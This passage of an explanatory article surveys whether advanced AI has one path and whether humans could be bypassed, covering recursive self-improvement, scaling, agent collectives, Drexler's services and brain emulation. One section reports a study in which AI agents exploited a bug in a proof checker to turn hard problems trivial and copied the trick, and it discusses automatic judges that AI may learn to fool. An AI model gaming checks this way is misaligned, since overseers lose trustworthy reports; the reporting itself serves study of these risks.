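# Is there only one path to advanced AI, and could humans be bypassed in its development?

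## What "a unique path" and "bypassing humans" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or writing software. Most of the best-known systems today use large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, program code or instructions for other software. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use them to help build the next ones. This practice has revived two old questions. The first is whether advanced AI can be developed in many ways, or whether physics, economics and competition leave only one. The second is whether people could lose their role in developing AI, and then in the economy and government, without anyone having decided that they should.

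Neither question has a single answer as it stands, because "advanced AI", "path" and "bypass" each cover several different things.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The comparison comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares this definition with three others and finds them somewhat ambiguous. It adds the requirement that the change be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. A machine can meet this requirement without resembling a human mind. The paper's example of a narrower kind of transformation is nuclear weapons, which permanently changed relations between great powers despite having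 little place in the everyday economy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, whatever its effects. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the median person as the standard. They expect the first AGI to be far better than people at many tasks, because current models already are.

Superintelligence lies well beyond that. Older writers meant a machine cleverer than the best human minds. Genewein and colleagues ask for more: a system that outperforms large organisations of experts at virtually everything people do. As an illustration they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and do so perhaps ten times faster. (The year matters. With unlimited technology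 the specialists could build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem.)

They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decline to use it, partly because people would still have to steer such a system towards results people find worthwhile. The definition is still useful because it shows how far apart the two thresholds may be, since a machine could surpass every human organisation and still perform better with people working with it.

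### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to develop better AI, which then helps more. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares it to a family in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Someone asks an AI to create a better AI, its child, then asks the child for a child of its own, and so on. He adds that someone has to define "better", and people may end up asking each new AI to refine that definition too.

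Companies disagree on how much of this has to happen before the name applies. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported in September 2026 that some use it for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

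Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion more clearly in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened, even counting the human brain as a technology, since parents do not design their children's brains. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Ball's employer has an interest in the matter, but researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, reached a compatible finding. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated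 AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several laboratories attribute most of their new code to AI, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The limit to disclosed systems is important because the laboratories publish no systematic figures on how much of their research they have automated.

Recursion does not by itself produce runaway growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, illustrates this in *Recursion, Magic* with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose an engineer runs one on its own code and gains 20 per cent in speed. The faster compiler has time to find a few more savings, which bring the total gain to 24 per cent. The next round brings it to 24.8, and the total levels off at 25 because each round adds a fifth of the previous round's gain. In general,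 if every unit of improvement brings a further k units, performance levels off at 1/(1 − k) times its starting level when k is below one, and grows without limit when k is one or more. People who agree that AI is improving AI can therefore still expect very different outcomes.

### Licklider, Good and Vinge

The main positions in this debate are older than the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) expected people and computers to work as partners. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. But the result suggested a division of labour in which computers did the clerical work and people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

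Licklider conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected people and computers to work in partnership until then, for an uncertain length of time. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

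Five years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) described what might end the interim. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted it built early because he believed that human survival depended on it. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he didn't guess how its successors would work, because machines would design them. He thought it more likely than not that the first one would be built in the twentieth century.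 The century ended without one, but today's leading AI systems use neural networks, which supports his guess about the design.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took up Good's runaway but rejected his proviso. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His "Singularity" is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over from humans in driving progress. He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He urged researchers to take amplifying human intelligence as seriously as AI, and thought it was probably the easier route, but he did not ask anyone to cut AI research.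 He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer but admitted that he had not, because it might create a sinister elite and because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

### Four things that could be unique

The claim that there is only one path can be about the destination, the route, the order of the steps or the timing. If it is about the destination, it means that advanced AI, or some other superhuman intelligence, will come whatever people do. If it is about the route, it means that only one sequence of technical steps leads there. The order of steps is narrower, since two routes may differ in most respects and still share a step that has to come first. Timing is about when it happens and how fast.

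Vinge was firm about the destination: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He was open about the route, listing four possibilities, and he again named several in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). His one definite claim about order was that self-aware machines could not come before hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. On timing, he said that he would be surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030.

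The "if" in his sentence is a real condition, because Vinge allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short, and progress might level off before anything woke up. He also noted that three of his four routes depended largely on better computer hardware. Although the routes have different endpoints, a lasting halt in hardware progress would have blocked or delayed most of them together.

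Technological determinism is the view that technology develops in a largely fixed order, which human choices can speed up or delay but not change. Path dependence is the tendency of early and partly accidental choices to fix which technology prevails later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, a typewriter layout patented in 1878 that most people still use. A path-dependent route starts as one of several and later becomes the only practical one, so a lack of alternatives today does not show that there were never any.

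### Two kinds of bypass

Bypassing humans means that people are no longer needed and so lose their influence. It can happen inside AI research, when machines do the work of the researchers and engineers who now build AI. It can also happen in society, when employers no longer need workers, states no longer depend on their citizens and people no longer shape the culture around them. Writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a social bypass that happens piecemeal, without a sudden seizure of power. Vinge partly anticipated this. He expected truly productive work to fall to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and he repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

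In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Ball put the workforce of each leading laboratory in the single-digit thousands. These people are a small share of all workers, so all of them could stop doing research while the rest of the economy kept hiring, at least for a time.

The reverse is also possible and easier to overlook. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Much intellectual work could then become a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving and human researchers stayed in charge of every laboratory. How much this would displace people is uncertain, because many tasks may still require a person. Genewein and colleagues expect those tasks to become bottlenecks that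 employers feel growing pressure to automate.

### A scale of human roles

Within research, bypass is a matter of degree. The table orders human roles from the most involved to the least.

| Human role | What people do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Write code, run experiments, interpret results | Helps as a tool, or nothing |
| Directing it | Choose and specify each task | Carries out the task |
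| Checking it | Accept, reject or correct results | Chooses its own tasks and methods |
| Setting its goals | Decide what the research is for and what counts as better | Plans, executes and evaluates |
| No effective say | Hold a title or sign a form | Settles everything that matters, including the goals |

A laboratory can bypass humans more in some jobs than in others. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of the jobs involved in making a model: theory, coding, the engineering that turns a toy model into a product, the search for training data, and safety checks. Coders may soon work without writing any code, but it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

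The scale helps readers interpret company announcements. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its model research and development. Mint explained that this means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's automated "research intern" likewise carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

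The bottom of the scale is the hardest part to recognize from outside, because people may still be present. Licklider used the term "humanly extended machines" for systems that were meant to be fully automatic but kept human operators, mainly for functions that engineers could not automate. Ball addresses the same danger in *Iron Makes Iron* when he asks for human control "not just in name but in actual fact". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses the observation that every loop of automatic improvement assumes some signal can stand in for human judgment. Each time a team lets a test score decide which version of a model to keep, it gives up a little human checking, perhaps for good reasons and without thinking of it as a transfer of control.

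### How the two questions bear on each other

If there are several routes, people could favour one that keeps them involved. Vinge was interested in amplifying human intelligence partly for this reason. But closing one route is not enough to keep people involved. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways from AGI to superintelligence that could run in parallel, one of which is recursive improvement. A government that stopped AI from designing its successors would leave the others open, including larger models and large collectives of AI agents. Such a ban might keep human researchers involved in AI development without protecting anyone else's role in the economy.

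Even if there were only one path to advanced AI, its timing and the conditions under which it arrived would remain open, including who checked the work and who set its goals. Vinge was certain about the outcome, but he compared the situation to an avalanche that small things can trigger. He thought people have some freedom over the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one. The only path might also require people. According to Zittrain in the Harvard Gazette, some researchers think today's systems match past patterns and are poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. If they are right and nothing replaces those systems, developing advanced AI will require human researchers throughout, even if it is inevitable.

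Competition is the strongest link between the two questions. Vinge used it to argue that nobody can prevent advanced AI, but it also influences which route developers take. If people slow the work down more than they improve it, a company or country that removes them gains on its rivals. Developers may then all end up on the route that involves the fewest people, even if other routes are possible. Competition also gives employers a reason to keep people who improve the work more than they slow it down.

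## Proposed routes through machine intelligence

Most writers who expect superintelligence have described more than one way to reach it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, and that failure on one route is only weak evidence that superintelligence will never arrive. This argument depends on how independently the routes can fail. Later proposals make this easier to judge because they describe in more detail how each route would work.

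### Bostrom's argument from many routes

Some of Bostrom's routes start from human brains, either copying them into computers or improving them biologically. In an article for The Conversation the same year, he described three routes that start with software. The first uses principles from the brain, such as networks of neurons and learning by reward, without copying its biology. The second works out intelligence mathematically from first principles. The third relies on brute computing power, for instance in genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep the best and vary them again. Bostrom thought several routes would eventually succeed but did not know which would be first.

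He preferred the mathematical approach because it would force programmers to understand what they were building, whereas brain-inspired and brute-force methods could succeed without that understanding. Today's large language models look more like the methods he wanted to avoid. Companies train these neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power, and nobody can fully explain how a particular model reaches its answers.

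How much having several routes raises the chance of reaching advanced AI depends on whether they share obstacles. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If all three depend entirely on one thing, such as whether computers can become powerful enough, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 50 per cent, the same as with a single route.

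The truth could easily lie between these figures. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of overcoming the shared obstacle, after which each route has an independent 62.5 per cent chance of success. Each route still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Bostrom described connections between the routes. He expected work on brain emulation to advance brain-inspired AI before it produced a good emulation, and he thought that a catastrophe caused by some other technology could prevent superintelligence altogether. Both make the routes more likely to succeed or fail together. But failure on one route can also help another, because money and researchers can move to it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may pursue new kinds of AI more intensely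 if larger models stop improving. If enough effort moves, the chance that some route succeeds could be even higher than the chance calculated for independent routes.

### Scaling and effective compute

The four pathways in *From AGI to ASI* start at AGI, later than Bostrom's routes. Genewein and colleagues assume for their analysis that developers have made AI sufficiently safe along the way, which they acknowledge is a large assumption.

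Scaling means building larger models, training them on more data and giving them more computation, including more time to work on each answer, as companies have done for the past decade. Performance has often followed approximate power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computation cuts a model's prediction error by about the same proportion. Forecasters can extrapolate from these results, which they cannot yet do for the other three pathways.

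Effective compute combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round to about tenfold. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. Algorithms, the largest factor, improve through research, so much of what looks like scaling already depends on finding better methods.

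The main uncertainty is how ability grows with computation. Progress may be smooth or uneven, and returns may diminish. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this alone determines whether AI can advance beyond AGI, because companies could also run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each much faster than a person. It would be hard to deny that this was a step beyond AGI, even if no single copy had become smarter. They think the more important question is how long companies can keep multiplying their money, chips and energy.

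On this pathway, people would keep a large role as investors, builders and engineers, but models would learn less from them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers would then rely more on simulations and model-generated material, and people would mainly set up the process and check the results.

### New paradigms

A paradigm shift would replace the present method of building AI. Developers now train a very large network to predict human-made data, adjust it with further examples and rewards, and release it in a form that no longer learns. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method is not enough for AGI. They distinguish a shift from an evolution of the present method, which would add missing parts such as better memory or the ability to learn after release. A shift might involve a completely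 new architecture, a new training procedure, or chips that work more like neurons.

They consider true shifts almost impossible to predict. A better method may also show its advantage only at very large scale. Somebody would then have to pay for the hardware and engineering before knowing whether the idea was any good, and existing equipment might not suit it.

How long this pathway needs human researchers depends on when AI can make conceptual leaps itself. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by giving an AI only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not do this. AI could still change the researcher's job without passing this test. A system that only tests human ideas faster could shorten the search for a new method, and the search might then need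 fewer people.

### Collectives of agents

A group of AGIs might achieve more than any of its members could alone, as groups of people do in universities and companies. Developers could design such a group, such as a fully automated corporation, or one could form through a market in which AI agents buy and sell services. Copies of the same system can exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management.

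Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the population of AI workers might grow 25-fold a year, though it is unclear how much cleverer the group would become as a result. Human organisations benefit from members with different skills, whereas today's AI groups often consist of one general model given several sets of instructions. Their gains often come from working in parallel, which helps little when the steps of a problem have to follow one another. Larger groups also need more coordination.

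People could set the goals of such a group and the rules of its market, but they would struggle to follow its work. The agents might produce more than anyone could read, and the market as a whole might behave in ways that no participant understood. This pathway leads most directly to humans being bypassed in society, because an automated corporation can replace managers and workers far outside AI research.

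### Recursive improvement

The last pathway is recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms for it and compare each with a process that made people more capable.

The genetic mechanism changes the design of the system, as when AI writes better training code, finds better architectures or improves chip layouts. This mechanism may matter more for AI than it has for people, because an AI can in principle edit its own code faster than human genes change.

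The memetic mechanism resembles human culture. The design stays the same, but proofs, software tools and worked solutions accumulate, and later systems can consult or learn from them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go in a similar way. It played against itself and used search to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network on the results and searched again with the improved network.

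The cooperative mechanism is the division of labour. Specialised agents do the same work with fewer resources, and the saved resources support more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book.

Like Yudkowsky's compiler, these loops might level off or keep accelerating, and there is no historical precedent for predicting which. AlphaZero had an unusual advantage because every game ended with a definite result, whereas general intelligence has no comparable test of success. Even fully automated researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

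AI already helps write research code, tune training settings and design hardware. It could gradually take over from people, first in writing code, then in designing experiments and finally in judging the results. Because human feedback is slow and expensive, Genewein and colleagues expect pressure for more autonomous systems.

### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues also list seven bottlenecks and possible ways around them. They leave open which bottlenecks would only slow progress and which would stop it. The first three columns below follow their account, and the last is an inference from it.

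| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it | Pathways most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs short | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data | Scaling |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, large building programmes | Scaling and collectives |
| Limits of the neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks never reach AGI | Additions to the method, or a new method | Scaling, and any pathway that needs AGI first |
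| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers and more efficient experiments | Paradigm shifts and recursive improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning by interacting with the world; large groups of agents | Scaling and recursive improvement |
| Evaluation problem | Developers cannot measure general ability above the human level | Automated tests and AI help for human judges | Recursive improvement most, but potentially all four |
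| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition | Potentially all four, depending on the restrictions |

The effect of research becoming harder is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI could do their work, a tenfold annual increase in effective compute would provide 18 times as many researchers in about 15 months. Part of that increase comes from higher spending, so if spending stayed constant and the other two growth rates did not change, it would take almost two years. The comparison covers only the thinking, since extra researchers do not make a physical experiment run faster.

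The evaluation problem bears more directly on the role of people. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and others in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats or bring in the experimenters. The researchers believe such powers could have contained the cheating.

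This happened in mathematics, where answers are easier to check than in most fields. Developers who remove people from coding can still check whether the code works. If they also remove people from checking, they have to trust an automatic judge that other AI systems may have learned to fool.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as an agent, or a group of agents, with broad goals. The services would be a growing collection of systems that perform limited tasks and can together do whatever a general AI could. One of the services would be developing new services. If a customer asked for something new, development systems would interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test a product, and monitor it in use.

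In Drexler's example, a superhuman AI translator might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry to handle difficult texts, but its task would end once it had translated the text. As Scott Alexander put it in a 2019 *Book Review*, the system would still be just a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

The services could improve recursively without any one of them redesigning itself. Drexler reasoned that advances in AI would let people automate human tasks in general, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Improvement would then take place across the tools of a whole industry. Drexler thought a single agent able to transform itself would be harder to build, and he expected high-level services to come first.

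He also described a continuing role for people. AI could take over much of the daily work of research, improving basic algorithms quickly in an inner loop, while people set its goals, guided the process and monitored it from outside. People would take more care over the products that AI developers released into the world.

Integrated agents might still outcompete such services. Somebody has to choose among separate services, combine their results and decide what to do next. An agent that did all this would save time and wages. It would also suit an owner who had an open-ended goal, such as profit, and did not much mind which services were used to achieve it. Genewein and colleagues agree that very capable AI need not be an agent, but they think the pressure to reduce human oversight will favour autonomous agents.

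Drexler held that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight of design work adds value. His argument is most convincing where work is judged by what the customer wants, as in designing a house. It is weaker in financial trading or cyber defence, where results are easier to measure and waiting for a person can cause losses.

Events since 2019 have only partly supported Drexler's model. In a 2023 retrospective, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that the model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. Companies still train models centrally and provide fixed versions as a service, much as he described. But a company can now sell one general model for thousands of different tasks and let it act as an agent. Such a model is able to do much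 more than it does, and is limited mainly by its training, instructions and permissions.

### Whether the present method is enough

There is a long-running dispute about whether developers can reach AGI by extending current approaches. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers on this and other questions for a report published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey had 475 respondents. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76 per cent of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

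The question asked only about current approaches, not whether AGI was possible or how soon it might come. Somebody who expected AGI within five years, after one new idea, could have answered "very unlikely". The sample also matters. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67 per cent of respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Academics usually have less access to the largest systems, but they also have less financial stake in them.

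The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several of the panel's reasons for doubt: poor long-term planning, no continuous learning, no structured memory of past events, and weaknesses in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that text contains too little of what people and animals know about the world. He thinks a machine should learn a world model, largely from video and other sensory data. A world model predicts how a situation will change if the machine takes a particular action, so the machine can compare actions before choosing one. He considers language models the wrong foundation for such a system.

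Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" supports scaling as a route to advanced AI. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2019 that general methods using growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. The lesson is bitter for experts because the knowledge they build into a system may soon help less than a larger computer would.

But computing power isn't enough without a method that uses it well. Genewein and colleagues point out that exhaustive search fails even in chess, because there are far too many possible games. Strong chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of them and depend on good judgments about which moves to consider. Sutton's lesson therefore supports methods that improve with more computation, but it doesn't show that language models are the best of them.

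Benchmark results from 2026 are strong evidence against one sceptical prediction, that systems built on language models would soon stop improving. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the tier, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

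AI systems have also made similar progress outside mathematics, on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about half a per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information it has available while working.

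Both scores came from the same model, so the improvement came from the software around it. At least some of the problems with memory and long tasks that sceptics list may therefore be solved by adding software to existing models, without a new foundation. The result does not show that this approach will also work for continuous learning or causal understanding.

The results also do not show that scaling alone was enough. Genewein and colleagues say that later stages of training, often with artificial tasks and rewards, have begun to use as much computation as the original training on human data, or more. The AAAI respondents could reasonably say that developers made progress by changing the approach. Supporters of the present method could reply that these changes extended the method without replacing it.

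A stronger sceptical argument concerns the invention of new concepts. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if its training text had the usual length but contained only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reach general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. On this view, high benchmark scores may show only mastery of problems that people already know how to pose and check. There is too little writing from before Newton to run this thought experiment as described, but near-perfect scores on existing tests do not refute the argument.

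### Separate routes or parts of one

The boundaries between the pathways depend partly on how each author classifies methods. LeCun presents world models as an alternative to language models, while Genewein and colleagues list them both as a possible paradigm shift and as an evolution of the present method. They treat search while a model is answering as part of that method, whereas *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, counts it among the paradigm shifts. *Grounded Scaling* also says that the literature converges on the four pathways and cites Bostrom's book among its sources, although Bostrom's routes included brain emulation and biological enhancement, which are not among the four. Counting routes is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance of reaching advanced AI, because an author can turn one route into two by describing it in more detail.

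Of the four pathways, recursive improvement overlaps most clearly with the others. Its genetic mechanism produces better designs, perhaps including new paradigms. Its memetic mechanism supplies data for scaling, and its cooperative mechanism makes collectives more productive. It is therefore largely a way to pursue the other three pathways with fewer people.

The four pathways run in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues note that they may also speed each other up. A more efficient algorithm lets a company train a larger model or run more agents on the same chips, and those agents may then find another efficient algorithm. This reinforcement makes rapid progress more likely, but it also means that a shortage of chips or a failure of evaluation could hold back several pathways at once.

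All four routes also start from AGI, so none can begin as described if developers never reach it. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence than to stop at the human level. Progress would stop there only if several bottlenecks proved insurmountable at once. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger after AGI than before it. Before AGI, the present method and its extensions share much of the risk of failure, although a true paradigm shift could still provide a separate way forward.

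A laboratory that focused on scaling and left research to its human staff might not need them for long. If scaling succeeded, the laboratory would have a more capable model that was cheaper to run, and so a stronger reason to let the model do the research.

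## Proposed routes through human minds

Bostrom also described routes to superintelligence that start from people. Scientists might copy a human brain into a computer, parents might select embryos for intelligence, and surgeons might connect brains directly to computers. People would become more capable, or at least be succeeded by minds that began as human. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI, but AI has since advanced much faster.

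### Mapping a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model that works the same way as a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention. An emulation would contain the structures that store the person's memories, so it could recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

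To build a brain emulation, researchers first record neurons in a living animal to learn how the cells respond to each other. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, run the network on a computer and connect it to a physical or simulated body.

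Complete brain maps exist only for small animals. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which they call the largest brain map so far by neuron count. A human brain has roughly 520,000 times as many neurons.

The largest maps by volume cover fragments of mammal brains. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) maps about a cubic millimetre, which contains 523 million synapses according to MICrONS Explorer's *Cortical mm3*. It has about 82,000 neurons according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*, but about 120,000 according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human sample of similar size has about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked only 104 of them by the time of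 the 2025 report. The fly's whole brain is far smaller than either sample, at about 0.04 cubic millimetres according to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Tissue | Approximate volume | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.04 mm³ for the brain | Over 166,000 |
| Part of a mouse's visual cortex | 1 mm³ | 82,000 to 120,000 |
| Part of a human temporal cortex | 1 mm³ | 16,000 |
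| Whole human brain | 1.2 million mm³ | 86 billion |

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the expense has come from correcting the mapping software's mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and correcting the map a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Newer AI methods make far fewer errors, which brings the cost of correcting a map of a cubic millimetre of tissue down to about the cost of imaging it.

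Even if AI removed all need for human correction, the microscopes would still be a large expense. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that electron microscopy of one human brain would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. A newer technique swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can distinguish the synapses. The post estimates this could take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion, if engineers can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best method of preparing tissue. The technique also shows which proteins are present at a synapse, which electron microscopy mostly does not show.

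### Turning a map into a working brain

Computers can already run networks close to the size of a human brain. The same post describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, which used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at about 1/120 of real speed. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, compared with the post's figure of 170 trillion for a human brain. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, so a simulation of that size cannot reproduce it. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says no brain has a validated working model, even in animals with only a few hundred neurons.

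*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much behaviour follows from wiring alone. The researchers turned a wiring map of a female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple neurons, using the settings of an earlier brain model without adjusting them. They then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven passed the test, which required a pathway to produce the expected response and to lose it when the researchers shuffled the connections. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter tastes suppressed it.

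They also put the network in a simulated body and let it search for the sources of smells among obstacles. It reached 95 per cent of the sources, while a shuffled network in which every neuron kept the same number of connections reached 18 per cent. This is good evidence that the measured wiring matters. The behaviour also depended on rules the researchers wrote to turn smells into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps.

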